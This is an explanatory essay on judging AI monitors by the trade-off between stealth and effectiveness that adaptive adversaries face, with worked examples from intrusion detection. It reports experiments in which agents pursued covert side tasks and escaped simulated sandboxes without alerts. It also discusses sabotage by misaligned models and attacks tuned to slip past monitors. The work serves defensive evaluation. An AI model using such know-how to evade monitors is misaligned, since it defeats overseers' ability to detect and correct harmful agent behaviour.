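# Scoring AI monitors by the trade-off between stealth and effectiveness they force on adversaries

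## Monitors, false alarms and adversaries who adapt

An AI monitor is a system that reads an AI agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and flags whatever looks harmful. An agent is a language model that uses tools to run code, browse the web and edit files, often for hours without anyone watching every step. Developers usually score a monitor by the share of test attacks it catches. A different score measures how much an attacker who adapts to the monitor can still achieve at each level of risk of getting caught. This idea and much of the vocabulary come from intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that searches system logs for break-ins.

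In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call monitors the main form of oversight for the agents that AI companies run in-house.

### What a monitor reads

A monitor examines a transcript, the record of one run of an agent from the opening request to the last action. Most monitors are language models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the common arrangement, in which one model reviews another's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. The chain of thought is the text a model produces while working towards an answer, and it can reveal a purpose that is unclear from the actions alone.

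In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured how much reading an agent's reasoning helps monitors. Each agent had an open main task, such as looking up a vote count on Wikipedia, and a covert side task, such as installing a software package with a known security hole. The monitor knew only about the main task. When GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting completed the side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average from its actions and outputs alone, and 80% of the time when they could also read its reasoning. The reasoning made much less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may be because METR had only summaries of it or because monitors caught that model very often even without it. The experiment used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, so the percentages are rough.

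Some monitors use a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it computes). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. It starts with probes on these activations, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally human responders.

A monitor's timing also matters. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes offline monitors, which read transcripts after the actions have happened and flag some for human reviewers to judge. Other monitors work in real time. A monitor that blocks a request or an answer, instead of only flagging it, is a filter; chatbot companies use filters against requests for help with weapons, for example. A false alarm from a filter turns away an honest user, while one from an offline monitor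 takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. But an offline monitor also catches real problems late, possibly after the damage is done.

### From a transcript to a flag

A monitor built from a language model usually gives each transcript a suspicion score. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) uses a typical instruction, which requires the model to end its review with a number from 0 to 100, where 0 means certainty that the agent did nothing suspicious, 50 means no idea, and 100 means certainty that it did something unacceptable.

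A monitor flags a transcript if its score is at or above a threshold. The scores are rarely accurate enough as probabilities to justify setting that threshold at 50%, so METR ran its monitors on innocent transcripts and chose the threshold that would flag 5% of them. With this method, harmful transcripts need to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores don't need to be accurate probabilities. For one pairing of monitor and agent, the threshold was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one run, the agent did its side task and then checked on it in a way METR thought a human would find odd, but the transcript scored 0.03 and was not flagged.

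The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases the monitor does not flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate, so a monitor that misses 10% of harmful cases detects 90%.

Neither rate means much without the other, because lowering the threshold raises both. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of harmful transcripts and flags 0.1% of harmless ones at a threshold of 90. At 60 it catches 90% and flags 1%, and at 30 it catches 98% and flags 10%. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots detection rate against false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. A perfect monitor's curve goes straight up the left-hand edge, and a monitor that guesses at random gives a diagonal line.

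Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random harmless one. Most of that area lies at false-alarm rates too high for practical use. For this reason, *Control OSWorld* (2026), which tests monitors on agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, also reports the area under the curve up to a 3% false-alarm rate, and detection rates at 1%, 3% and 5%.

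The same work shows that a monitor's results depend heavily on what counts as one case. A monitor can score the whole transcript once, or score each step and flag the transcript if any step crosses the threshold. Step-by-step scoring can catch an attack while it is still under way, and *Control OSWorld* gives credit only for a flag no later than the step that completes the harm. But it also gives a long harmless run many chances to be flagged by mistake. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, a harmless run of 100 steps would be flagged about 9.5% of the time.

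### Rare harm, many alarms

Because harmful transcripts are rare, even an accurate monitor's flags can be mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful transcripts and about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. A reviewer who opens flagged transcripts at random will find real harm in about one of every 1,100.

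The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Write *b* for the base rate (the share of all transcripts that are harmful), *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Then

share of flags that are true = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

With *b* = 0.00001, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01 this comes to 0.0009, or 0.09%. For the invented monitor's three thresholds, the same million transcripts give:

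| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Flags to read per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60% | 0.1% | 6 | about 1,000 | about 170 |
| 60 | 90% | 1% | 9 | about 10,000 | about 1,100 |
| 30 | 98% | 10% | 9.8 | about 100,000 | about 10,200 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 30 adds 90,000 false flags and, on average, less than one extra catch. At 90% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000 for half of all flags to be true.

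Intrusion detection faced the problem of false alarms long before AI agents existed. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) imagines a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that catches everything needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share of real alarms falls to 58%. If it catches everything but its false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the share falls to around 2%. The share therefore depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Axelsson also worried that the person reading the alarms would soon learn to ignore them. Security people had known for decades that intruders benefit when guards have grown used to false alarms.

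*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a measurement of one working security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or about 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Nearly half the alerts correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason.

AI companies evidently set their monitors to raise far fewer alerts than research tests do. The trade outlet SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI covered tens of millions of runs in its first five months of monitoring internal coding agents, and that about 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of those came from the company's own deliberate tests. The alert rate was at most one in 10,000 runs, whereas METR's 5% setting would have produced at least 500,000 alerts. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which covers behavior such as coherent scheming. This is good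 news if the monitor would have caught such a case, but alert counts don't show what it missed.

A monitoring system can reduce the number of false alarms that reach human reviewers by passing flags from a loose first stage to a stricter second one. But later stages also discard some true flags. If the first stage catches 95% of attacks and the second keeps 90% of those, reviewers see 85.5% of attacks. GovAI criticises Anthropic for publishing how often its monitors flag test attacks without publishing the share that reaches a person after the later stages.

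### Which harms adapt

So far we have assumed that the set of harmful transcripts is fixed. Whether that assumption holds depends on where the harm comes from.

Much of the misbehaviour by AI agents is accidental. An agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong folder, or works around a restriction because that was the quickest way to finish the job. An ordinary detection rate suits such mistakes well because they don't change in response to the monitor. If the monitor caught 90% of them last month, it should catch about 90% next month, provided the agent and its work stay much the same.

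Human misusers, by contrast, can adapt. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack notices when a filter blocks a request, and can try a different one or tell others what got through. As people keep trying, their requests stop resembling those in the test set.

The remaining source is a model that acts against its overseers. GovAI gives the example of a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from its developer's, that uses its access inside the company to sabotage AI risk research. Such a model could adapt by working out that a monitor is present and planning around it. It could also adapt without planning, because if developers penalise a model in training whenever the monitor flags it, training favours any behaviour that goes unflagged, whether or not it is harmless. Accidental misbehaviour can become adaptive in this way, so the two kinds are not fully separate.

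Models mostly adapted badly in METR's tests. Agents told to be discreet often did suspicious things in plain view and rarely disguised them cleverly, though METR had not trained or tuned them to do this. Newer models do better. AISI told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach) while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so silent escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The result measures ability under instruction and is weak evidence of how often a model would try this unprompted.

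An adaptive adversary is a person or model that changes its behaviour in response to the monitor. Against such an adversary, a monitor's miss rate depends as much on the attacks used in the test as on the monitor itself. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them.

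### What the adversary gives up

A smuggler trying to get cigarettes past a customs inspector might succeed 99 times in 100 with one carton under a coat, 80 times in 100 with ten cartons in a suitcase, and 5 times in 100 with 500 cartons in a van. The smuggler has to choose between a larger load and a better chance of getting through.

Stealth is the probability that an attack on a monitored system goes unflagged at a stated false-alarm rate, and it corresponds to a smuggler's chance of getting through. The definition needs the false-alarm rate because an inspector who searched every traveller would stop nearly all smuggling but also effectively close the border. Effectiveness is how much of its goal an attack achieves on a stated scale, and it corresponds to the size of the smuggler's load. For a saboteur, the scale might be the damage to a research project, and for someone misusing a chatbot,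 it might be how useful the answers are.

The attacker's frontier is the greatest effectiveness the adversary can achieve at each level of stealth. For the smuggler, it is the largest load that has a 99% chance of getting through, the largest with an 80% chance, and so on, over every way of packing the goods. If the inspector gets a scanner, the largest load with an 80% chance might drop from ten cartons to three. The single carton under the coat would still get through as before, but the inspector would be much better, and the frontier would be lower as a result.

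Which point on the frontier an adversary picks depends on what it would lose if caught. On average the van delivers 25 cartons a trip, the suitcase 8 and the coat about 1. A smuggler who risks only the goods should therefore take the van, but one who faces prison may prefer the coat. Adversaries of AI monitors differ in the same way. A user who can open a new account after a ban has little to lose, while a model whose developer would shut it down after detecting one act of sabotage has a lot to lose. The frontier covers both, so nobody has to guess which one the monitor will face.

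METR's "percent uncaught" combines stealth and effectiveness into one number: the share of runs in which the agent both completes the side task and avoids being flagged. An agent that always completes the task but is always flagged scores zero, as does one that always fails but is never flagged. The score therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that needs only more stealth to become dangerous from one that needs only more skill.

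## Why a single detection rate can rank monitors wrongly

A detection rate is an average over a fixed set of test attacks, so it doesn't show which of them got through. Expecting the same rate after deployment means assuming that real attacks will resemble the test attacks. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this the stationarity assumption and point out that an adaptive adversary breaks it.

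The assumption fails because the adversary moves last. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers*, study people who fool face-recognition systems with masks, makeup and printed photos. They treat the contest as a game in which the defender picks a detector and the attacker then picks whichever attack pays best against it. The payoff of attack *i* is

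payoff = *r* × (1 − *p*ᵢ) − *k* × *p*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ

where *r* is the reward for getting through, *p*ᵢ is the probability that the detector catches attack *i*, *k* is the cost of failure and *c*ᵢ is the cost of mounting the attack. If all attacks cost about the same, the attacker simply uses the one with the lowest *p*ᵢ. Suppose a detector always catches nine kinds of mask and always misses a tenth. On a test with equal numbers of each kind it scores 90%, and it is useless against anyone who can buy the tenth mask.

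Attacks on AI systems also differ in how much they achieve, so the adversary has to weigh effectiveness against stealth. Engineers made an earlier form of this argument about industrial plants. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) shows the trade-off in a simulated control system, where the best attacks become easier to detect as they become more effective.

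### Two monitors and three attacks

Suppose a company is choosing between monitors A and B, both with a 1% false-alarm rate. The adversary has three attacks, which would do 100, 60 and 20 units of harm. Multiplying each attack's harm by its chance of going unflagged gives its expected undetected harm.

| Attack | Effectiveness | Chance unflagged by A | Chance unflagged by B | Expected undetected harm against A | Expected undetected harm against B |
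|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-strength | 100 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2 | 8 |
| Medium | 60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | **30** | 6 |
| Small | 20 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 19 | **12** |

On a test set of full-strength attacks, A catches 98% and B catches 92%, so the company buys A. The adversary then switches to the medium attack and can expect 30 units of undetected harm. Against B, the most it could have expected was 12 units, using the small attack. A therefore allows two and a half times as much harm as B, despite its higher detection rate.

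The ranking depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. With equal numbers of all three attacks, A would catch 51% and B 74%, and the company would have chosen correctly. If the medium and small attacks are equally common, A scores higher only when full-strength attacks make up more than about 86% of the test. Test sets do tend to be weighted toward full-strength attacks, because testers usually give an agent a specific harmful task and look for runs that complete it, as METR did with its side tasks. They often count an attack that does only a fraction of the harm as a failure and exclude it.

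A more realistic mix of attacks would not solve the problem either, because the mix depends on the monitor. The adversary uses the medium attack against A, which catches 50% of those attacks, and the small attack against B, which catches 40%. So even if the company learned about every real attack and calculated each monitor's detection rate in live use, A would still look better. B's rate is lower because B pushes the adversary to use attacks that are hard to spot and do little damage.

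Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, work out what a good defence looks like when the attacker weighs reward against the penalty for being detected. At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, every attack in use gives the attacker the same payoff. If one gave a higher payoff, the attacker would use only that one, and the defender would respond by watching for it more closely. The attacker's payoffs under B are fairly even at 8, 6 and 12, while under A they are 2, 30 and 19. A is extremely good at stopping the attack with a payoff of 2, but a sensible adversary would not try that attack when another yields 30.

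The one difference between their model and the table is that the attacker keeps the reward even if caught. That suits a malicious phone app that earns money before the app store removes it. They acknowledge that it doesn't suit spam, because a user never sees a blocked email. The logic of evening out the payoffs applies whether or not a caught attacker keeps the reward.

### Reversals in real tests

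The numbers for A and B are invented, but rankings have reversed in experiments too. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. One defence, PIGuard, is a filter that classifies each piece of incoming text as clean or suspect. Another, called sandwiching, puts reminders of the user's request around the text. With the small model Qwen3-4B as the agent, the average share of attacks that succeeded was:

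| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |

PIGuard looked five times as good as sandwiching against fixed attacks, but no better than having no defence against attacks that adapted to it. The fixed and adaptive results are not directly comparable, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which the researchers picked because the undefended model was already vulnerable there. But all the defences faced the same 40 cases, so their adaptive results can be compared with each other, if only roughly. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive attacks again succeeded more often against PIGuard (18.8%) than against sandwiching (7.1%). The experiment counted each attack as a success or a failure, so it shows what happens when attackers choose their method, but it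 didn't test attackers who settle for less harm.

Biggio and colleagues found something similar in older kinds of detector. They trained eight spam filters that performed almost identically on ordinary email, then simulated a spammer who could change a limited number of words in each message. The filters got worse at very different rates as the limit rose, and one was clearly the best at every limit. They also compared two settings of a network intrusion detector. The setting that did slightly better on clean data did worse once an attacker controlled about 1% of the detector's training data.

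### When the frontiers cross

So far the adversary has wanted the most undetected harm on average. Other adversaries might require a certain level of stealth and do as much harm as they can within it. For each required level, the attacker's frontier gives the most effective attack in the first table that is at least that stealthy.

| Required stealth | Greatest effectiveness against A | Greatest effectiveness against B | Better monitor |
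|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.02 | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| Above 0.02, up to 0.08 | 60 | 100 | A |
| Above 0.08, up to 0.10 | 60 | 60 | Tie |
| Above 0.10, up to 0.50 | 60 | 20 | B |
| Above 0.50, up to 0.60 | 20 | 20 | Tie |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.95 | 20 | None | B |
| Above 0.95 | None | None | Tie |

An adversary that needs a stealth of 0.3 can achieve an effectiveness of 60 against A and 20 against B. One that will accept a stealth of 0.05, or a 95% chance of being flagged, can achieve 60 against A and 100 against B. The frontiers cross, so neither monitor is better against every adversary. A company that mostly fears a cautious model should choose B, while one that mostly fears reckless attackers seeking the worst possible outcome might reasonably choose A.

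Curves of this kind do cross in practice. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compared image classifiers trained to withstand tampering. The attacker could change the brightness of every pixel by up to a fixed limit, on a scale from 0 to 255. When the limit was 1, a classifier trained on tampered images had the lowest error rate of four, at 38%. When the limit was 8, it had the highest of the four, at 92%, while another classifier's error rate rose from 43% to 73%.

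They also proved that checking a few more limits isn't enough, in general, to rank two classifiers. For any two sets of limits with none in common, it is possible to construct a case where one classifier beats the other at every limit in the first set and loses at every limit in the second. Yet 12 of the 22 conference papers they surveyed gave results for a single limit. Comparing monitors at one point on their curves has the same problem, although the curves for image classifiers measure the size of the tampering instead of the harm done.

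### Harms that are all or nothing

Some harms are all or nothing. For example, a thief can't log in with half a password. If only the full-strength attack in the table were worth anything to the adversary, ranking by detection rate would correctly put A first, since A misses 2% of those attacks and B misses 8%.

It did so only because the table has one full-strength attack. Usually the adversary can choose among several ways to do the same thing. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar deal with this case, since every face-spoofing attack has the same reward, getting in. Suppose there are two ways to steal a file. Monitor C catches 99% of attempts by one route and 60% by the other, while monitor D catches 85% by either. If nine-tenths of the test attacks use the route where C catches 99%, C scores about 95% and D scores 85%. But a thief who can choose the route gets past C 40% of the time and past D 15% of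 the time.

For an all-or-nothing harm, the frontier shrinks to a single number, which is not an average but the chance that the stealthiest successful attack goes unflagged. It is worth checking that a harm really is all or nothing, because a test with a pass mark can make sabotage of a research project look that way when an agent could delay the project by a day, a month or a year.

### Adversaries who know little or search badly

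The argument assumes that the adversary can find the attack that best combines stealth and effectiveness, which many real attackers may be unable to do. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors that use machine learning, outsiders can't see inside a deployed detector or freely test inputs on it. Much academic work on evasion assumes they can, and uses gradients, which show how each small change to an input would move the detector's score. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes Apruzzese and colleagues as saying "Real attackers don't compute gradients," and the 2026 paper cites earlier work in which they knew of no concrete evidence that anyone had used gradients in a real intrusion.

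This is good evidence against one method of adapting, but much weaker evidence against adapting in general. *A No-Defense Defense* itself describes simple changes that need no knowledge of the detector as the most practical attacks. An adversary facing monitor A only needs to try something less ambitious, which doesn't require gradients either. Attackers can also learn by trial and error and from each other. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) got attacks past a former OpenAI monitor after developing them only against substitutes. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), guards for language models that had cut a fixed attack's success to nearly zero failed in about one episode in three once the attacker adapted.

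*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven published defences for image classifiers, recommends that testers assume the adversary at least knows the model's design and how its developers trained it, and can try inputs on it. Biggio and colleagues likewise advise designers to assume that very little will stay secret. This seems about right for a public chatbot, where users see every refusal, but it may overestimate an AI agent inside a company, which might never learn which of its transcripts the monitor flagged.

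Testers don't have to choose between a perfect adversary and a hopeless one. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar suggest sorting attackers into groups, by budget or skill for example, and weighting the results by the size of each group. Suppose a share *q* of adversaries can pick the best of the three attacks in the first table, and the rest know only the full-strength one. The average expected undetected harm is then

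against A: 2 × (1 − *q*) + 30 × *q*

against B: 8 × (1 − *q*) + 12 × *q*

The two are equal when *q* is 0.25. If fewer than a quarter of adversaries can choose well, A is the better monitor and the naive test ranked them correctly; above a quarter, B is better. The objection can therefore be correct, but anyone who relies on it needs a reason to believe that *q* is small and will stay small. That assumption looks risky for AI agents, because AISI found newer models much better at getting past a monitor.

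### One number for reports and rules

A detection rate is easy to publish, and a regulator can set a minimum for it. GovAI recommends that companies report the share of synthetic attack transcripts that their monitoring sends to human reviewers, and the share of those that the reviewers escalate. Even this would improve on some current disclosures. For example, OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, but GovAI notes that this means little if employees only notice obvious misbehaviour.

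A frontier is harder to report than a detection rate because it requires a scale for effectiveness and a search for attacks. Companies could do either in a way that flatters their monitors. But they could also inflate a detection rate by picking easy test attacks, so a required minimum of 95% means little unless the regulator specifies the attacks.

Frontier scoring can still give a single headline number. That number could be the greatest effectiveness at a stealth of 0.3, which is 60 for A and 20 for B, or the greatest expected undetected harm, which is 30 for A and 12 for B. For all-or-nothing attacks, it could be the error rate on the worst attack. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar built a face-spoofing detector to do well on that measure and tested it on 13 kinds of attack, with the threshold set so that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate were equal. Older detectors beat it on most kinds. On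 its worst kind, though, its error rate was 9.7%, 37% lower than the best older detector's worst result, an advantage that a table of averages would have hidden.

Taking the worst result over a fixed list of attacks still does not test a defence against an adaptive adversary. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) makes this point about an image defence whose developers ran a set of standard attacks, reported the lowest score and called the attacks adaptive. An attack is usually called adaptive only if the attacker designs it around the particular defence.

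Any single number also gives developers a target to optimize for. Risse and colleagues noticed that on two image datasets, the error curves of some classifiers bent at roughly the amount of tampering the developers had trained them to resist, which may indicate overfitting to that amount. A monitor tuned to score well at a stealth of 0.3 might do poorly at 0.2. The simplest remedy is to publish the underlying table, with each attack's effectiveness and its chance of going unflagged, so that readers who worry about different adversaries can calculate their own numbers.

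### When a detection rate is enough

A detection rate is enough for accidental misbehaviour, which doesn't adapt to the monitor, as long as the test cases resemble the accidents that happen in practice. It also works when the adversary has no real choice of attack. For example, if criminals are passing around a piece of malware they can't modify, a company can judge its monitor against that malware by the share of copies it catches, at least until someone writes a new version.

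If one monitor is at least as good as another at catching every attack, at the same false-alarm rate, then the detection rate and the frontier can't rank the two in opposite orders. The better monitor can't have a lower detection rate on any mix of test attacks, and its frontier is never higher. This condition is demanding because it covers every attack the adversary could use, including those the testers never thought of. It can fail even when a developer only adds to a monitor. Suppose the developer runs a second monitor alongside the first and flags anything that either one flags. No attack becomes harder to catch, but false alarms go up. To get back to a 1% false-alarm rate, the developer has to raise the thresholds, and some attacks that the first monitor used to catch may get through.

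## How network intrusion detection came to score the attacker's payoff

Intrusion detectors, too, were first judged by their detection rates. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the first large comparison of them in 1998. It did this for DARPA, the US military's research agency, using a simulated air force network. According to *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003), one day of that network's traffic contained 660,000 sessions, of which 43 were intrusion attempts. The organisers calculated each detector's detection and false-alarm rates and compared the ROC curves.

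Axelsson checked published results against the false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 that his imaginary installation needed. Several detectors had rates 10 to 1,000 times higher. The best detector in the DARPA test came close, but detection rates in that test fell sharply on attacks the designers had not seen. Axelsson expected this problem to get worse once companies sold such detectors, because intruders could then study the detection patterns and vary their methods.

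### Putting a price on mistakes

The next step was to count costs. Ulvila and Gaffney, building on work they had published in 2001, start from two kinds of mistake: responding to a false alarm and failing to respond to an intrusion. Let *C* be the cost of the second divided by the cost of the first. As before, *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. If the operator responds to every alarm and to nothing else, then

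expected cost per session = *C* × *b* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*) × *f*

in units of the cost of one false alarm. In their example a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, and the base rate is the 43 in 660,000 from the DARPA test. The best setting of one detector then catches 72% of intrusions with a false-alarm rate of 0.015%, and the expected cost is 0.009 per session. With no detector at all it would be 0.033.

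The best setting depends heavily on the base rate. The operator would do best to ignore this detector's alarms if fewer than about one session in 15 million were an intrusion, and to treat every session as an intrusion if more than one in 140 were. Ulvila and Gaffney therefore reject the area under the ROC curve as a score, because it doesn't account for the base rate or the costs.

Their formula still assumes that intruders behave the same way whichever detector they face. Meanwhile, attacks that imitated normal behaviour were showing that results on a fixed test set could be badly misleading. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, responded by adding an adversary to the cost calculation. The tester decides how far an intruder could plausibly push the detector's error rates and then redraws the ROC curve. If a share *β* of attacks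 could become undetectable, and a share *α* of innocent events could start to raise alarms, each point on the curve moves:

new detection rate = *d* × (1 − *β*)

new false-alarm rate = *f* + *α* × (1 − *f*)

The intruder can also change how often it attacks, within limits. The tester then picks the detector and threshold with the lowest worst-case cost.

Cárdenas and colleagues tested a simple detector that flags a program run when its input is longer than a set length. They counted a missed attack as a loss of 850 and a false alarm as a loss of 100. In two weeks of the DARPA data, with 81,108 program runs and 13 attacks, the threshold with the lowest expected loss caught every attack, and its expected loss was 0.028 per run. Over three other weeks, the same threshold's loss was 0.069 per run, about two and a half times as high, even though attacks were less than half as common. When they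 instead planned for a tenth of attacks getting through, they chose a higher threshold, and its loss over those three weeks was only 0.027 per run.

This is decent evidence that defenders should plan for worse conditions than those in the test, but not evidence about adaptive adversaries, because nobody in the data was reacting to the detector. Ordinary programs ran with longer inputs in some weeks than in others. The intruder in the model also aims only to raise the defender's costs, and every missed attack costs 850 regardless of what the intruder gained.

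### The observable attack space

Collins and Reiter (2008), in *On the Limits of Payload-Oblivious Network Attack Detection*, started from the attacker's goals. They studied two attacks by a bot, a program that attacks automatically from a machine the attacker controls. In a harvesting attack, the bot contacts many machines to take them over. In a scanning attack, it only tries to find out which machines are there.

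Collins and Reiter's data came from a network with more than 16 million addresses. The logs recorded which machine contacted which, when, and roughly whether the connection worked, but not what the machines sent each other. They therefore described attacks using only what such a log can show. They call the set of forms an attack of a given type can take, as seen in a given kind of log, an observable attack space. Theirs has two dimensions. Aggressiveness, *a*, is the number of addresses the bot contacts in 30 seconds, and success, *s*, is the share of those addresses that have a real machine. An attack with *a* = 40 and *s* = 0.5 reaches 20 real machines every 30 seconds.

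They used five detectors, each of which raises an alarm when one measurement of a 30-second log passes a threshold:

- the number of addresses contacted by the busiest machine (threshold 150)
- the total number of machines communicating (447)
- the size of the largest group of machines linked by their connections (110)
- the entropy of the addresses contacted, which rises as traffic spreads over more of them (8.1)
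- the longest run of failed connections from one machine (6)

Collins and Reiter first chose a false-alarm budget, then set the detectors' thresholds to meet it. They allowed the five detectors together one false alarm per analyst's typical eight-hour shift. A shift has 960 periods of 30 seconds, so the combined false-alarm rate had to be about 0.1%.

Collins and Reiter estimated the detection probability at each point in the attack space by generating random attacks with the chosen values of *a* and *s*, adding them to logs of real traffic and counting how often the detectors raised an alarm. They ran 100 trials for each of 140 combinations of *a* and *s*. The combined detectors always caught a bot that contacted 100 or more addresses in a period. A bot that contacted 40, half of them real, was unlikely to be caught. They point out that most real attacks they had seen were far more aggressive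 than this, and that any one of the detectors would catch those.

### From detection to payoff

A detection probability does not show how many machines the attacker ends up with. For that, Collins and Reiter assume that the bot takes over every real machine it contacts, that it makes *k* attempts of 30 seconds each, and that each attempt has the same independent probability *p* of detection. If the defender catches the bot, it blocks it and recovers every machine the bot took. The attacker's payoff is then

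expected machines held = *a* × *s* × *k* × (1 − *p*)^*k*

More attempts mean more machines but also a greater chance of losing them all. Suppose the bot reaches 20 machines per attempt and the detector catches 10% of attempts. The attacker does best to stop after nine or ten attempts, with an expected 70 machines. If the detector caught 50% of attempts, the attacker would do best to stop after one or two, with an expected 10 machines.

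Collins and Reiter then scored each detector's efficiency as the proportion by which the detector reduces the number of machines attackers can expect to take over, added up across the whole attack space.

| Detector | Efficiency against harvesting |
|---|---|
| Largest connected group | 0.73 |
| Longest run of failed connections | 0.22 |
| Total machines communicating | 0.14 |
| Entropy of addresses | 0.01 |
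| All five combined | 0.80 |

They give no separate score for the busiest-machine detector, because all the simulated attacks stayed below its threshold.

The failed-connections detector was one of only two that caught a substantial share of attacks over most of the attack space, but its efficiency was less than a third of the other's. It catches bots that keep contacting addresses where there is no machine, and those bots would have taken over few machines anyway. Monitor A in the invented example had the same fault. Lowering the detector's threshold from six failures to three would raise its efficiency to 0.50, but would presumably also cause more false alarms.

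The efficiency score weights all combinations of *a* and *s* as if attackers were equally likely to use each one, whereas a rational attacker would choose the one with the highest payoff. The score therefore doesn't measure the attacker's frontier, and an efficiency of 0.80 doesn't mean that the best attack loses 80% of its payoff. The map of payoffs behind the score is much closer to a frontier, because it shows the highest payoff an attacker can get.

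### What a tolerable number of alarms can buy

The defender can also use the formula in reverse, starting from a chosen payoff and calculating how many false alarms it would have to tolerate. To limit the bot that reaches 20 machines per attempt to an expected total of one machine, the detector would have to catch 95% of first attempts.

Collins and Reiter found that none of the detectors could stop attackers from reaching their goals while keeping false alarms acceptably low. Settings sensitive enough to stop them produced more than ten false alarms an hour, while Collins and Reiter had allowed for one every eight hours. The best detector, which measures the largest connected group, had to run at a false-alarm rate of 5% against some attacks and 32% against others. With 120 periods an hour, those rates produce about 6 and 38 false alarms an hour.

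If the defender insisted on almost no false alarms, the same detector could limit the attacker to about 15 machines over most of the attack space. A company could use that figure to decide whether losing 15 machines to a careful attacker was tolerable, which it could not do with a detection rate. Collins and Reiter concluded that defenders would need more detailed logs, a better way to handle false alarms or a willingness to accept larger losses.

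The result is different for scanning because the attacker still knows which addresses had machines after the defender blocks the bot. The expected payoff is the number of new addresses the bot checks per period divided by the probability of detection per period. If the bot checks 30 addresses per period and has a 10% chance of being detected each time, it will have checked 300 on average by the time the defender blocks it.

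In the simulations, a slow scan could run for about 25 minutes before detection, but a fast scan could achieve just as much, because a bot that checks a huge number of addresses in its first 30 seconds has already achieved its goal. The detectors that forced harvesting bots to slow down gave scanning bots no reason to do so, and Collins and Reiter note that the scanning they saw in practice was loud and aggressive.

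### Strategies with a finishing line

*Payoff Based IDS Evaluation* (Collins, 2009) turned this into a general method. It treats a detector as a "design specification for the attacker", who will build whatever attack works best within it. The tester describes a strategy by its payoff, by what the attacker loses when caught, and by a limit at which the attacker has won.

| Strategy | What the attacker gains | What it has left if caught | When it wins |
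|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Machines taken over | Nothing | It holds the whole network |
| Reconnaissance | Knowledge of which machines exist | Everything learned so far | It has mapped the whole network |
| Saturation | Traffic that ties up a target | The bots not yet blocked | The target can't cope |
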